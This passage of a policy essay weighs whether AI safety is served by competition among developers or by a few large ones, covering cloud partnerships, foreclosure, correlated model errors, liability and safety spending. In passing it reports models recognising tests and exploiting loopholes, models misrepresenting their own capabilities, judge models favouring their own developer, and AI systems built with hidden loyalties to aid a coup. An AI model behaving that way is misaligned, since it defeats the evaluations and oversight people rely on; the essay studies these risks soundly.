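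In the three partnership cases, the CMA did not assess whether the deal harmed competition. Merger law applies to changes in who controls a company, and a long cloud contract can make a developer dependent on its supplier without such a change. Anyone bringing a general antitrust case would have to show actual or likely harm.

### How foreclosure could happen

To shut out a rival, a firm needs both the power and a reason to do so. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) identifies four points at which large technology firms have this power: computing resources, data, access to models and the distribution of products. A cloud provider could put its partner's competitors at a disadvantage without refusing to serve them, by making them wait longer for chips, charging them more, or bundling its partner's model with office software that their customers already use.

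Whether a cloud provider has a reason to cut off an independent AI developer depends on what it would gain. A provider might make $300 million a year by renting computing power to the independent, and also own 25 percent of a competing developer. If it cut off the independent and customers worth $1 billion a year in profit moved to the competitor, the provider's share would be $250 million, less than the $300 million it gave up. If it owned the competitor outright, it would gain the whole $1 billion and end up $700 million a year ahead. But if the independent could move to another cloud and keep its customers, the provider would lose $300 million and gain nothing.

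A cloud provider therefore has more reason to foreclose rivals to protect its own models than to protect a minority stake in another developer, although a share of that developer's revenue adds to the motive. Access to alternative providers helps protect developers from foreclosure. Google benefits when its Gemini models succeed, yet it supplies Anthropic with chips and computing power. Anthropic could take its business to Amazon or Microsoft, and Google also owns part of Anthropic. A small developer that only one provider can serve has less protection.

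The partnerships can also shut out smaller cloud providers. When a developer commits to spending billions of dollars with one provider, smaller ones lose the chance to win a customer large enough to justify a new data centre. FTC staff warned that this could eventually leave all developers with fewer places to rent computing power. Technical ties also make it harder for developers to switch providers. Some software is written for one type of chip, for example, and Microsoft designed a supercomputer specifically to train OpenAI's models.

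### Hugging Face and Cursor

Two acquisitions in 2026 raised the same problem in the distribution of models. In September Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish open-weight models and others download them. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) puts Hugging Face's annual revenue at $150 million, so the price is about 86 times its yearly sales. Nvidia may expect the platform to grow quickly, and may also expect to sell more chips through owning it.

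Nvidia could steer users toward its own chips without banning anything, by making sure that new models run well on them with CUDA and letting support for other chips fall behind. If a model works immediately on Nvidia's hardware but needs a week of adjustments on AMD's, users have a good reason to choose Nvidia.

Nvidia has pledged to keep the platform open and to support other companies' chips. It has some incentive to do so, because wider use of open-weight models increases demand for chips, and users can copy the published models to another site if the platform becomes biased. Still, the pledge would be hard to enforce. A competitor could easily show that Nvidia had blocked its hardware, but would find it harder to show that Nvidia had deliberately delayed fixing a fault.

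The U.S. Department of Justice is making inquiries about the purchase, and ten civil society organisations have asked European competition authorities to investigate it. The EU may lack the power to do so. Normally it reviews a deal only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU, and Hugging Face does not earn that much worldwide. In 2024 the EU reviewed Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, another company below the threshold, and Nvidia challenged the review in court. A ruling was due in December 2026. A test based on turnover can miss a company whose importance is much greater than its sales, as with Amazon and Anthropic in the UK.

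In Cursor's case, a developer controlled the supply. Cursor is a programming tool that offers models from several developers. SpaceX, which owns xAI, bought it in 2026, so OpenAI was now supplying a competitor. In August, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed doing so on 12 November.

This is a milder form of foreclosure than cutting off a firm's only source of chips, because Cursor can still offer models from xAI and other developers. But users who prefer OpenAI's models have to go elsewhere, perhaps to OpenAI's own programming tool. OpenAI could argue in its defence that a competitor handling its models' answers could use them to train its own models, much as one cloud provider in the FTC study planned to do with its partner's. The case makes it riskier for other application companies to sell themselves to a developer, since the buyer's rivals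 may withdraw the models their products depend on.

### Investors and the pressure to release

Large cloud contracts give a developer a reason to release models quickly. If OpenAI spread its $250 billion commitment to Azure evenly over six years, it would owe about $3.5 billion a month. Holding back a new model for three months to fix a dangerous fault would delay the income from that model, while OpenAI would still owe more than $10 billion for those months. The real payment schedule may be more flexible, and OpenAI could use the computing power for other work, but a larger commitment still makes a delay harder to afford.

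The investor has similar reasons to want an early release. It earns money when customers use the model on its cloud, when it receives a share of the developer's revenue, and when its stake rises in value. However, there is little public evidence that a cloud provider has pushed a developer to release a model before it was safe. The FTC study does not settle this question because it examined competition, but it describes one contract term that could affect safety. If a developer must offer each new model on its partner's cloud as soon as it offers the model directly, it may find it harder to start with a small group of its own customers, unless the contract allows an exception for tests.

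Under their October 2025 agreement, OpenAI was to share revenue with Microsoft until an independent panel verified that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do most work at least as well as people. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. The April 2026 agreement removed this conflict by making the payments independent of technological progress.

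The same investments have probably kept more developers at the frontier. At least one company in the FTC study believed that only a few developers could continue to improve on the best models, and that partnerships with cloud providers were an important way to get enough computing power. Without these partnerships, the frontier might have consisted largely of companies such as Google and Meta, which can pay for data centres with profits from their other businesses. A ban on strategic investments could therefore increase concentration among developers, even though it would weaken the cloud providers' influence over them.

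Partnerships also spread the ability to build frontier models. A provider that receives a developer's models and technical methods can become a frontier developer itself, or at least hold copies that it must protect. If either company has poor security, a thief can steal the model from it even if the other is careful.

### Cloud providers as a check

A company that rents out large amounts of computing power is well placed to notice who is training powerful models. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that cloud providers could help governments by protecting models and data centres from attack, keeping records of large customers, verifying what those customers are doing, and cutting off customers who break the rules.

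Much of this would not require a provider to read its customers' data. It already knows who pays the bill, how many chips the customer rents and for how long. Heim and colleagues argue that information of this kind can help to distinguish training a large model from running one, and can show how much computing the customer has used. A simple estimate is:

operations = number of chips × top speed × share of top speed achieved × time

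Take a customer that rents 10,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, about as many as an H100, and achieves 40 percent of that in practice:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations

A 2023 U.S. executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training any model with more than 10²⁶ operations. This customer would reach that threshold after about 290 days. A provider could predict this months ahead and ask what the customer was building.

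The method has gaps. A customer could divide the work among several providers, although training one model in distant data centres is slower and harder. Google and Meta can train on their own chips, with no outside provider to check them. The amount of computing is also only a rough guide to danger, because it is a poor indicator of whether a model has good safeguards, and because a criminal may need only a few chips to run an open-weight model that somebody else trained.

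Concentration makes this kind of oversight easier because governments can supervise three large providers more readily than dozens of small ones, and a customer that one of them rejects has fewer places to go. New cloud companies would weaken the check unless they kept the same records. But the large providers are the least independent of the developers they would be checking. Microsoft, for example, would have to report on a customer that brings in almost 11 percent of its revenue. According to Infobae, Microsoft still owned 24 percent of that customer in September 2026. If it cut the customer off for breaking a safety rule, it would bear much of the cost itself.

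## The case that competition and new entrants make AI safer

A cloud provider that owns part of its largest customer may hesitate to enforce safety rules against that customer. Supporters of a more open market want checks that do not depend on one company acting against its own interests. They hope customers, rivals, independent evaluators and governments will restrain a developer if each can turn to someone else.

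Narechania and Sitaraman, two American law professors, give the fullest legal version of this view in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that some of the best-known problems with AI, such as bias and weak privacy, may partly result from a lack of competition. They want competition alongside rules on how companies use AI, and do not claim that it is sure to solve these problems. They also think antitrust cases alone would come too late. The Open Markets Institute's *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest* makes a similar argument, drawing on the regulation of railroads, telecommunications and utilities. It calls for companies that control essential digital infrastructure to treat customers equally and make their systems work with those of others. In a 2025 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology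 (CSET), Corrigan argues for competition on grounds of innovation and national security.

Some technology investors also want to loosen the largest companies' hold on the market, but oppose most regulation of AI. They can agree with the antimonopoly writers about particular problems. Narechania and Sitaraman, for example, cite the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz's estimate that 50 software companies could add about $100 billion to their market value by leaving the cloud providers and running their own systems. But Narechania and Sitaraman reject "permissionless innovation", the policy of letting companies proceed freely until they cause substantial harm. They want both to free startups from dependence on large companies and to set public rules for the industry.

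### Customers who can leave

A customer who finds a product unsafe can buy a competitor's instead, and the maker loses the sale. Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to draft 100,000 letters a year. The model makes a serious error in 2 percent of them, a rival's model does so in 1 percent, and each error costs the hospital $50 to find and correct. Switching would save $50,000 a year. If it costs $80,000 in new software and staff training, the hospital recovers the money in about 19 months. The first developer therefore has to reduce its errors or risk losing the contract, a risk that a sole supplier would not face.

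Narechania and Sitaraman give the example of cancer-diagnosis software whose maker dominates the market because it alone has the necessary data. The company could raise its price and spend less on accuracy because hospitals would have no reasonable alternative. The advocacy group Public Knowledge adds that competition can make a dominant company pay more attention to its customers even without unseating it. This is a looser version of Baumol's point about the threat of entry.

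Narechania and Sitaraman also discuss a biased facial recognition system that police keep using because they have few alternatives. The police are the customer, but a false match harms the suspect. Another supplier would help only if the police cared enough about false matches to switch, or if a court or legislature made them care.

Customers differ in how much safety they demand. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, expects businesses and governments to be more cautious than consumers. A bank, for example, has lawyers, auditors and a reputation to protect, while a consumer usually knows much less about a model than its developer does, and other people may bear part of the harm. When a developer uses a model only internally, there are no customers who could leave over safety concerns. CNAS warns that such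 use may be hard for governments to see and could involve both misuse and models that act against their developers' intentions.

Even a careful customer cannot learn much about rare disasters from experience. Suppose one model causes a catastrophe once in every 10 million uses and another once in every 100 million. A company that uses either model 100,000 times a year has about a 1 percent chance of seeing a catastrophe in a year with the first and a 0.1 percent chance with the second. It will almost certainly see none with either, so it cannot tell from its own use that the second is ten times safer. Public test results could reveal the difference, but a customer might still ignore it if the victims would be strangers.

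Competition improves safety where customers want fewer errors, but it can weaken protection against misuse where they mainly want fewer refusals. A user who gets an unnecessary refusal, for example, may switch to a developer with weaker filters.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, raise a different objection. They argue that customers can already leave, so governments have little reason to intervene in the market for models. A natural monopoly exists when one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more firms can. If C is the cost of supplying a given quantity and two firms split the quantity Q into Q₁ and Q₂, then:

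C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

In the earlier example, training a model costs $1 billion and serving each user costs $20, so one developer can supply 100 million users for $3 billion. Two developers that each train their own model need $4 billion to supply the same users. This pattern worries Narechania, who has written that machine learning has features of a natural monopoly.

Goldstein and Salib answer that the second developer does not have to spend $1 billion, because it can match the best model about six months later at a fraction of the cost, as they say DeepSeek did with OpenAI's GPT-4o. If the follower spends $100 million on training and earns $20 per user above its serving costs, it breaks even with 5 million users instead of 50 million. One firm could still serve the market slightly more cheaply than two, but it could no longer keep the other out. They add that user data matters less than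 it once did, because developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained on its successful attempts at problems.

This is a good reply about the market for models, but Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave out chips and cloud computing, where Narechania and Sitaraman put much of their emphasis. Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that open models will solve the problem, because the developers of those models still depend on a few large companies for computing power, and those companies can favour their own products. Both pairs could be right about the part of the industry they examine.

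Customer exit works only if at least one other model is good enough for the job. A model six months behind the newest is probably good enough for drafting letters but may not be for defending a bank against hackers who use the newest one. A firm that builds on somebody else's model can give customers a real choice if the fault lies in the application, but if it lies in the underlying model, customers need a developer that trained a different one.

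### Rivals and evaluators who expose faults

Customers can act only on faults they know about, and developers have a reason to keep quiet about their own. *Beyond Monoliths* argues that frontier companies have incentives to under-test their models and under-report risks so that they can release them sooner. A rival has an incentive to expose those faults, and it has the staff and equipment to find them.

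A developer loses the incentive to expose a rival's fault if its own model has the same fault. Suppose a developer with $2 billion in yearly sales discovers that the market leader's model leaks private data. If only the leader's model leaks, publishing this might bring the developer $200 million in new business. If its own model leaks too, the news might make customers spend 10 percent less on AI from every developer, and it would lose $200 million. It would do better to repair its own model quietly. Corrigan complains that social media companies knowingly promoted extremist content and played down the risks to users' mental health. Those companies competed for users, but several used the same methods to keep people's attention, so attacking a rival's methods could have drawn attention to their own.

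Rivals may also be reluctant to offend one another. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that a company with a good antitrust case may decide not to sue a rival because its application runs on the rival's model or its cloud business needs the rival's chips. Similarly, a developer that rents computing power from a competitor could be reluctant to publish that competitor's faults, especially if computing power is scarce.

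A rival's criticism is not always reliable. The rival can choose tests on which its own model does well, or publish a security flaw before anyone has fixed it. AI models can also mislead customers. *Beyond Monoliths* cites a study, DarkBench, which found that models misrepresented their own capabilities and their advantages over competitors.

An independent evaluator loses nothing if every developer's model has the same fault. It also needs far less money than a frontier developer because it does not have to train a frontier model, so evaluation is the cheapest kind of entry and the least likely to add to the pressure for speed. But an evaluator needs access, permission to publish, and income that does not depend on pleasing the companies it tests. If developers can choose and pay their own evaluators, they may prefer lenient ones, and more competition among evaluators could then make the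 tests weaker.

Sole suppliers can hide good inventions as well as faults. Corrigan describes how AT&T, which had a lucrative monopoly in long-distance telephone service, invented the answering machine, the speakerphone and fibre-optic cable but did not release them because it feared they would hurt its existing business. In 1956 an antitrust settlement forced the company to license more than 7,800 patents free of charge. Economists later found that the licensing increased follow-on innovation outside telecommunications by 15 percent, much of it by small and medium-sized companies.

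Corrigan uses the story to argue for innovation in general, but it could also apply to safety. A dominant developer might delay a safer kind of model if it threatened sales of the current one. A new company with no product to protect would have less reason to delay. But some inventions are dangerous, and the power to withhold those is useful. CNAS notes that in April 2026 Anthropic decided not to publicly release its Mythos model, which had found a dangerous number of previously unknown security flaws in software. So a developer with strong rivals can still hold back a product, though competition makes it more expensive to do so.

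Corrigan acknowledges that too much competition can reduce innovation. He cites research in which innovation first rises with competition, then falls because companies earn less money to spend on research and rivals copy successful ideas more quickly. Safety research could suffer in the same way, particularly work whose benefits customers cannot easily see.

### Different systems and shared errors

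If every hospital uses the same diagnostic model and it has a fault, they all make the same mistake. Narechania and Sitaraman imagine this happening in a pandemic, when only one company can supply a diagnostic system fast enough and doctors have little time to check it. They worry about a similar failure in armed forces that rely on a single model to design equipment or respond automatically to an attack.

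Corrigan calls an industry of near-identical systems a "digital monoculture", after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. He thinks the American industry already resembles one in some ways, because its leading developers spent years building ever-larger language models in much the same way. He illustrates dependence on one product with the July 2024 failure of CrowdStrike's security software, which disabled computers in airports, hospitals and government agencies.

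*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows in a theoretical model that employers can make worse hiring decisions overall by adopting the same screening algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the method each used before. Suppose two employers each want to hire one person. If they share an algorithm and the first hires the top-ranked applicant, the second has to take the next name on the same list, along with any mistake in the ranking. If the second employer used its own method, it would make a fresh judgement of the remaining applicants, which can be worth more than the shared algorithm's extra accuracy.

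Buying from several developers helps only if their models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this using hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. They excluded correct answers because any two good models will often agree on those.

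| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average | Same wrong answer, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models are much less likely to agree by chance in the Hugging Face set, where most questions have ten possible answers, than in HELM, where they have four. Almost every pair of models agreed more often than chance would predict. When a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same answer more than 99 percent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

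Models from the same developer tended to share more errors, but accuracy mattered more in the HELM data. The regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different developers will give the same wrong answer on about 60 percent of the questions they both get wrong. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure rises to about 74 percent (0.602 + 0.055 + 0.054 + 0.026 = 0.737). Having the same developer adds only about two percentage points. This makes two frontier models less useful as independent checks on each other, since frontier models are usually among the most accurate.

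The measurements may exaggerate the problem. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people who had never met might choose the same one. Mistakes in the answer key would also make good models that agreed on the right answer look as if they shared an error. Multiple-choice questions cannot show whether the models would fail together in a cyberattack or while controlling a machine.

Shared errors reduce the value of a second model without eliminating it. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 four-choice questions and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 10 questions and will choose the same wrong answer on about 3. A person who checks every disagreement will miss only those 3. But if both models tend to fail on hard questions, they might both be wrong on 50 and give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those, or 30. Checking disagreements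 would still catch 70 of the first model's 100 errors.

The same problem affects plans to use AI for evaluation. *Beyond Monoliths*, most of whose authors work at the AI company Martian, proposes independent "judge" models that assess other models for qualities such as accuracy, legality and bias. It cites Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a group of independent judges can be more reliable than any one of them if each is right more often than not. If three judges are each right 80 percent of the time, the chance that a majority is right is:

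0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 ≈ 90%

If three AI judges are each right 80 percent of the time and make exactly the same mistakes, their majority vote is also right only 80 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. Some especially overrated models from their own developer. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each judge against answers known to be correct.

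Kim and colleagues then simulated a labour market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked people at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 percent got none. Some of those people may have been rightly rejected as poor candidates. Kim and colleagues also cite an argument that uniform judgements can help applicants on average, because those who receive offers have more employers to choose from. Still, a person whom one model wrongly rejects is much less likely to get a second opinion than you would expect from the number of employers.

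An entrant adds real diversity if it trains its own model with different data or methods. Fifty companies that build on one frontier model may offer different prices and designs but pass on the same fault. Even separately trained models can fail together if they run in the same data centre. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that an attack, a storm or an employee's mistake at one cloud provider could shut down dozens of applications, and that customers could not easily restart them elsewhere because the providers' systems do not work well together. Protecting against that kind of failure requires new cloud providers rather than new model developers.

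### Dispersed power

Many antimonopoly writers think the danger of a concentrated industry goes beyond poor products. Narechania and Sitaraman describe several ways in which AI companies could gain political influence. A company whose model answers questions for hundreds of millions of people can affect which subjects those people discuss and what they learn about each one. Its profits pay for lobbying on taxes and labour law as well as AI. Its owners and executives become rich enough to have political influence of their own.

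This influence could also prevent safety rules. Narechania and Sitaraman invoke the Collingridge dilemma, in which governments know too little to regulate a technology well when it is new, but find it very hard to regulate once its makers are powerful. They conclude that governments should act early on market structure, because its problems are already visible and do not depend on what the next model can do.

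More competition would not necessarily solve this problem. Companies that compete for customers can still lobby together through a trade association when they share an interest. Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which AI companies have no monopoly power and very thin profit margins but are still "immensely powerful" because the industry is so large. Having six such companies could prevent any one from dictating policy, but would not make them weak as a group.

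Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the most extreme danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A coup normally needs the help of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse to take part. Advanced AI could do their work. A small group might build AI systems that are loyal to its leaders, hide that loyalty in systems that other people trust, or keep the most powerful AI for itself.

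Competition offers the most protection against the last of these. If several developers have comparable models, none of them has overwhelming power, and the others can help defend against an attempted takeover. They can also search one another's systems for hidden loyalties. But a developer that is a year behind may not be able to help much, particularly if the leader is using AI to speed up its own research. And competition between companies offers little protection against a head of government who can order all of them to cooperate.

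Having more developers also means that more people could attempt to seize power. Suppose each developer has a 2 percent chance of producing such an attempt over some period, and an attempt has a 50 percent chance of success when there is only one developer. The overall risk with one developer is then 1 percent. Five developers would produce 0.1 attempts on average (5 × 0.02), so spreading the technology among them lowers the overall risk only if each attempt has less than a 10 percent chance of success (0.01 / 0.1). That seems plausible if the five are well matched and watch one another, but much less so if one is far ahead.

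This argument therefore only works if new companies with separate owners reach the frontier. Startups that build on the leader's model cannot counterbalance the leader, because it can cut off their access. Independent evaluators can help by looking for hidden loyalties, but they cannot match the leader's power. The argument is also weaker when the same cloud providers and chipmakers own stakes in several developers, because there are then fewer independent centres of power than there are companies.

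### A government that can change supplier

Safety rules are weaker when the government is reluctant to enforce them. If one company's models run hospitals, tax offices and military systems, suspending that company would do immediate harm, so its managers can expect leniency. CNAS warns that government could lose some of its power to protect national security if any AI provider becomes too big to fail, like a bank the state has to rescue because its collapse would do too much damage.

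With several suppliers, a government could suspend one and move its work to the others, and could negotiate better terms before a crisis. Corrigan reports that leaders at the U.S. Department of Defense have complained that having few suppliers makes it harder to obtain essential components and negotiate favourable contracts. He uses this experience to argue against protecting large AI companies for the sake of national security. He accepts that they are important to America's position in AI, but argues that shielding them would leave the government dependent on firms with little reason to improve.

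However, when one supplier is suspended, the others also need spare capacity to take over its work. Suppose four developers can each handle 100 units of work and currently handle 80. If the government suspends one, its customers have to move 80 units, but the other three developers have room for only 60. About 6 percent of all the work (20 of 320 units) would have to stop. If there were only two developers, the remaining one would have room for only 20 units, and 38 percent of the work (60 of 160 units) would have to stop. The shortage would be worse if computing power were scarce everywhere or if the government had to suspend a cloud provider that several developers used.

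Customers also need to be able to switch providers quickly, which would be harder if AI agents lock them in, as von Thun expects. For routine work, they could switch to a company that runs open-weight models, even if it has never trained a frontier model. For military or security work that depends on the latest capabilities, the government would probably need another frontier developer.

CNAS cautions, however, that having many developers may make it harder for a government to control access to powerful AI and coordinate safety practices.

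Governments can also misuse their choice of supplier. If a government wants an AI system for unlawful surveillance, a sole developer that refuses can block the project, at least for a time. If there are several developers, officials can cancel the contract and hire one that agrees. Being able to switch suppliers gives the government more power over each company, so courts and legislatures have to restrain the government as well.

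## The case that safety needs scale and few developers

Having several suppliers gives customers and governments alternatives, but each supplier then has to pay for its own testing, security and safety research, and each has a powerful model that could go wrong. Opponents of a more open market argue that developers should be large enough to afford this safety work, and that there should be few of them, because each additional developer increases the pressure to rush and adds another model to control.

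The claim that safety needs large developers and the claim that it needs few of them do not depend on each other. A market that grows fast enough can hold ten large developers, and a government could license only two laboratories and give both small budgets. Evidence that large developers do better safety work would therefore not prove that there should be fewer of them.

### Safety as a fixed cost

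Much of the cost of making a model safe is fixed, like the cost of training it. A developer that finds a way to stop its model from helping someone build a weapon can use the method whether it has one customer or a hundred million. Protecting the model from theft and testing it before release also cost about the same however many people use it.

In the earlier example, each user contributes $20 a year towards a training cost of $1 billion. Suppose an adequate safety programme costs another $300 million a year. A developer with 100 million users pays $3 per user and still makes a profit of $700 million. A developer with 10 million users would have to pay $30 per user, more than the $20 each one contributes, so it could not afford the programme even if training were free.

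The programme also raises the break-even point from 50 million users to 65 million. A market of 200 million users can then support three developers instead of four, so a high safety standard may reduce the number of developers even if nobody intends it to.

Some safety costs do grow with use, since a developer with more customers has more requests to screen for misuse and more complaints to investigate. But testing is becoming harder for all developers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often recognise when they are in a test, and exploit loopholes in it, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. If reliable tests become more expensive, small developers will have the most trouble paying for them.

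Even a large developer may do too little basic research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) points out that such research has high upfront costs and that much of the benefit goes to other companies. Suppose a project costs $300 million and would save each of five equal developers $100 million in future losses. It is worth $500 million to the industry but only $100 million to the developer that pays for it, so nobody starts it. A single developer with the whole market would start it, because it would get the full $500 million benefit. But this calculation counts only the developers' own losses, and even a monopolist has too little reason to prevent harm to third parties.

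The five developers could also contribute $60 million each, or a government could fund the research and publish the results. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, suggests requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The mutual would have its own reason to pay for safety research and could share the findings with all its members. It would probably not fund speculative new ways of building AI unrelated to its members' products. Sharing helps less with security and testing, which each developer must do on its own systems.

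### Research that needs frontier models

Anthropic's 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety* explains why a company worried about AI builds frontier models itself. Anthropic expected some of the most serious problems to appear only in models close to human ability. It also thought that some safety methods would work only on large models, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Finally, it wanted to see how the results of safety methods change as models grow, and to have convincing evidence if large models turned out to be dangerous.

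This is a strong argument for access to frontier models, but researchers can have access without owning one. The evaluator METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. According to METR's *Featured Research*, those companies have also given it model access and a computing allowance for its own research.

Outsiders still depend on what a developer chooses to show them. To review an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence the public cannot see, including internal tests and monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is accelerating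 AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies.

Some experiments also need more than access to a finished model. To find out whether removing dangerous material from the training data makes a frontier model safer, a researcher would ideally train the model twice, once with the material and once without it. At $1 billion per training run, few universities or evaluators could afford that. They can try the method on smaller models, but then they have to guess whether the result holds at the frontier.

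Anthropic's strategy also relies on other developers copying its safety practices. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach argues that Anthropic has to keep building what it calls dangerous to influence its rivals, but that they have less reason to copy it as it becomes a more serious competitor. He concedes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have adopted safety policies structured like Anthropic's, although they may have arrived at them independently. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such policies in 2025.

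### Who can pay for a disaster

A company cannot lose more than it owns, so it has less financial reason to prevent damage it could not pay for. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it has too little money to compensate its victims. Suppose a developer with $2 billion in assets has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $20 million, because it would go bankrupt before paying the rest. A safeguard that costs $50 million a year and halves the risk would save society $100 million a year but the developer only $10 million, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it. A developer with $100 billion in assets that expected to pay for all the damage would buy it.

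Trout tested whether AI developers could pay $20 billion, which is about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Based on their finances in mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid, while smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. It was uncertain whether OpenAI and Anthropic could, because they would have needed more money from investors just after a disaster. Trout considered xAI better able to pay than its low revenue suggested because it was backed by Elon Musk's fortune.

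Anthropic's finances have improved a great deal since then. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that it had $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025, almost exactly the amount in Trout's test. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, puts the figure at $131 billion in October 2026, when the company published the prospectus for its stock market listing. Much of this money is already earmarked. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* cites a tally of up to $807 billion in agreements for computing power, chips and data centres over the coming decade, some of them conditional.

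The worst disasters would cost more than even these sums. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, set the threshold for catastrophe at $100 billion in financial damage or one million deaths. Anthropic could perhaps pay for one disaster at the bottom of that range. No company could pay for the largest ones, so a developer's size makes liability a better deterrent against moderate disasters than against the worst.

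A small developer could also buy insurance instead of growing. Trout expects insurers to reduce this problem for smaller developers, since $20 billion of cover would greatly increase what victims could recover. But he thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude harm from war-like acts, radiation and failures of critical infrastructure. Size also has a drawback, because a developer that is too big to fail may expect the government to pay for part of the clean-up.

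Trout concludes, to his surprise, that companies' ability to pay for accidents is probably not the main problem. He had argued the opposite in earlier work. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash for accidents, because the race for market share and the need to keep investors' support influence them more.

### How much developers spend on safety

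A developer that can afford safety research may still spend its money on something else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports the most specific figure available, Anthropic's estimate that about 6 percent of its research computing went to safety during one week of 2026. The estimate relies on labels that Anthropic describes as best-effort, and some research improves both safety and capabilities. Public figures on the share of staff who work on safety are even scarcer.

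The 6 percent can be turned into a rough sum of money. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express. Gan calculates from the prospectus that at least 73 percent of its computing expense went to something other than paying customers, such as research, internal work and free users. If research took about 73 percent and that week was typical, safety received:

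$8.95 billion × 0.73 × 0.06 ≈ $390 million

That figure, which excludes salaries, is a little over 4 percent of Anthropic's computing expense and about 2.4 percent of its $16.3 billion revenue for the half-year.

Others have asked for much more. Yoshua Bengio and other prominent researchers called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Trout cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. OpenAI pledged in 2023 that over four years it would spend 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then on controlling AI far more capable than people. Because that amount was fixed, it would be only 2 percent of the company's total if its computing power increased tenfold. OpenAI later disbanded the team responsible for the work.

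Wealth is a poor guide to which AI developers devote the largest share of their resources to safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) describes a common belief among safety researchers that Anthropic devotes the largest share to making AI go well, followed by Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with Meta further back. This ranking is based on reputation, but it places Meta below Anthropic even though Meta is much richer.

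Supporters of large developers can reply that the amount of computing used for safety matters more than its share of the total. Anthropic spent nearly four times as much on computing in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, so even a constant share for safety would have meant nearly four times as much safety computing. Gan's main scenario takes its risk judgements from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. It assumes that safety progress depends on the share, and has a 75 percent chance that people lose control of AI. When Gan assumes that progress depends on the amount, the chance falls to 59 percent without any change in the developer's priorities. Both figures come from a model with assumed risks, but the disagreement over whether the share or the amount matters is real. If more powerful models need proportionately more safety work, a growing budget may only keep up with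 that need.

Gan also infers from the prospectus that Anthropic sells customers less computing than they would buy because it wants to keep more for research. He concludes that extra computing for safety should come from the share used for capabilities research. A developer that turns away paying customers to improve its models could probably do more safety research too.

### A lead long enough for caution

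The case for having few developers is mainly that competition leaves less time for careful testing. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, describes the problem. A developer that takes longer to test than its rivals may lose the market to them, so each may test less than it would like everyone to. The paper calls for more cooperation rather than fewer firms, and suggests joint research and more outside oversight. It argues that cooperation is more likely if developers trust one another and would lose little when a partner broke its word.

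A developer with a long lead can slow down without anyone's cooperation. In Gan's scenario, the leading developer goes from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts in 18 months, and its closest rival is about a year behind. The leader uses 50 percent of its computing power for research on capabilities, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. Suppose it moves half of the capability computing to safety. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power and that the capacity for research doubles every year. The leader then finishes after t months:

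t = 12 × log₂(1 + (2^(18/12) − 1) / m)

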